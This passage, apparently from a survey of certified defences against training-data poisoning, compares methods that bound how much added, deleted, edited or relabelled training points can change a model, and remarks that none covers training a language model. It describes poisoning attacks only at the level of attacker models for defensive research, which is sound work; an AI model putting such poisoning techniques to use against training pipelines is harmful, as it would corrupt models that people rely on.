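None of the certificates described here covers the training of a language model. The closest case is an experiment on film reviews in which Sosnin and colleagues trained a small classifier on features from GPT-2, an early language model. They were studying privacy, and their bounds covered the classifier but not the training of GPT-2.

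### The certificates compared

The results below are not a ranking, because the attackers, datasets and measures differ.

| Method | What it limits | Attacker | Learner | Example of a reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues (2017) | average loss, approximately | adds points that pass a filter | one linear model with a convex loss | at most 7% error on handwritten 1s and 7s at ε = 0.3, with an oracle filter |
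| Levine and Feizi | changes to one prediction | adds or deletes points; an edit counts as two changes | vote of models trained on separate parts | half of MNIST test images correct despite 509 changes |
| Wang and colleagues | changes to one prediction | same as for Levine and Feizi | vote of models trained on overlapping parts | 50.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correct despite 10 changes |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | changes to one prediction | flips labels | linear model averaged over random labels | half of CIFAR-10 test images correct despite 175 flips |
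| Jia, Cao and Gong | changes to one prediction, with a small chance of error | adds, deletes or edits points | vote of models trained on random subsets | less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images correct despite 10 poisoned points |
| Rose and Oprea | changes to one prediction, with a small chance of error | edits training points and the test input, within set distances | vote of models trained on noisy random subsets | over 45% of handwritten 1s and 7s correct with 2% of training images altered |
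| Sosnin and colleagues | the parameters that training can reach | edits, deletes or replaces points | one model trained by gradient steps in a fixed order | accuracy on retinal scans no lower than before retraining, with up to about 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 |
| *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* | the exact worst result on a given test set | edits or replaces points | one small linear model in the experiments | worst attack proved for up to 5 label flips among 100 points |
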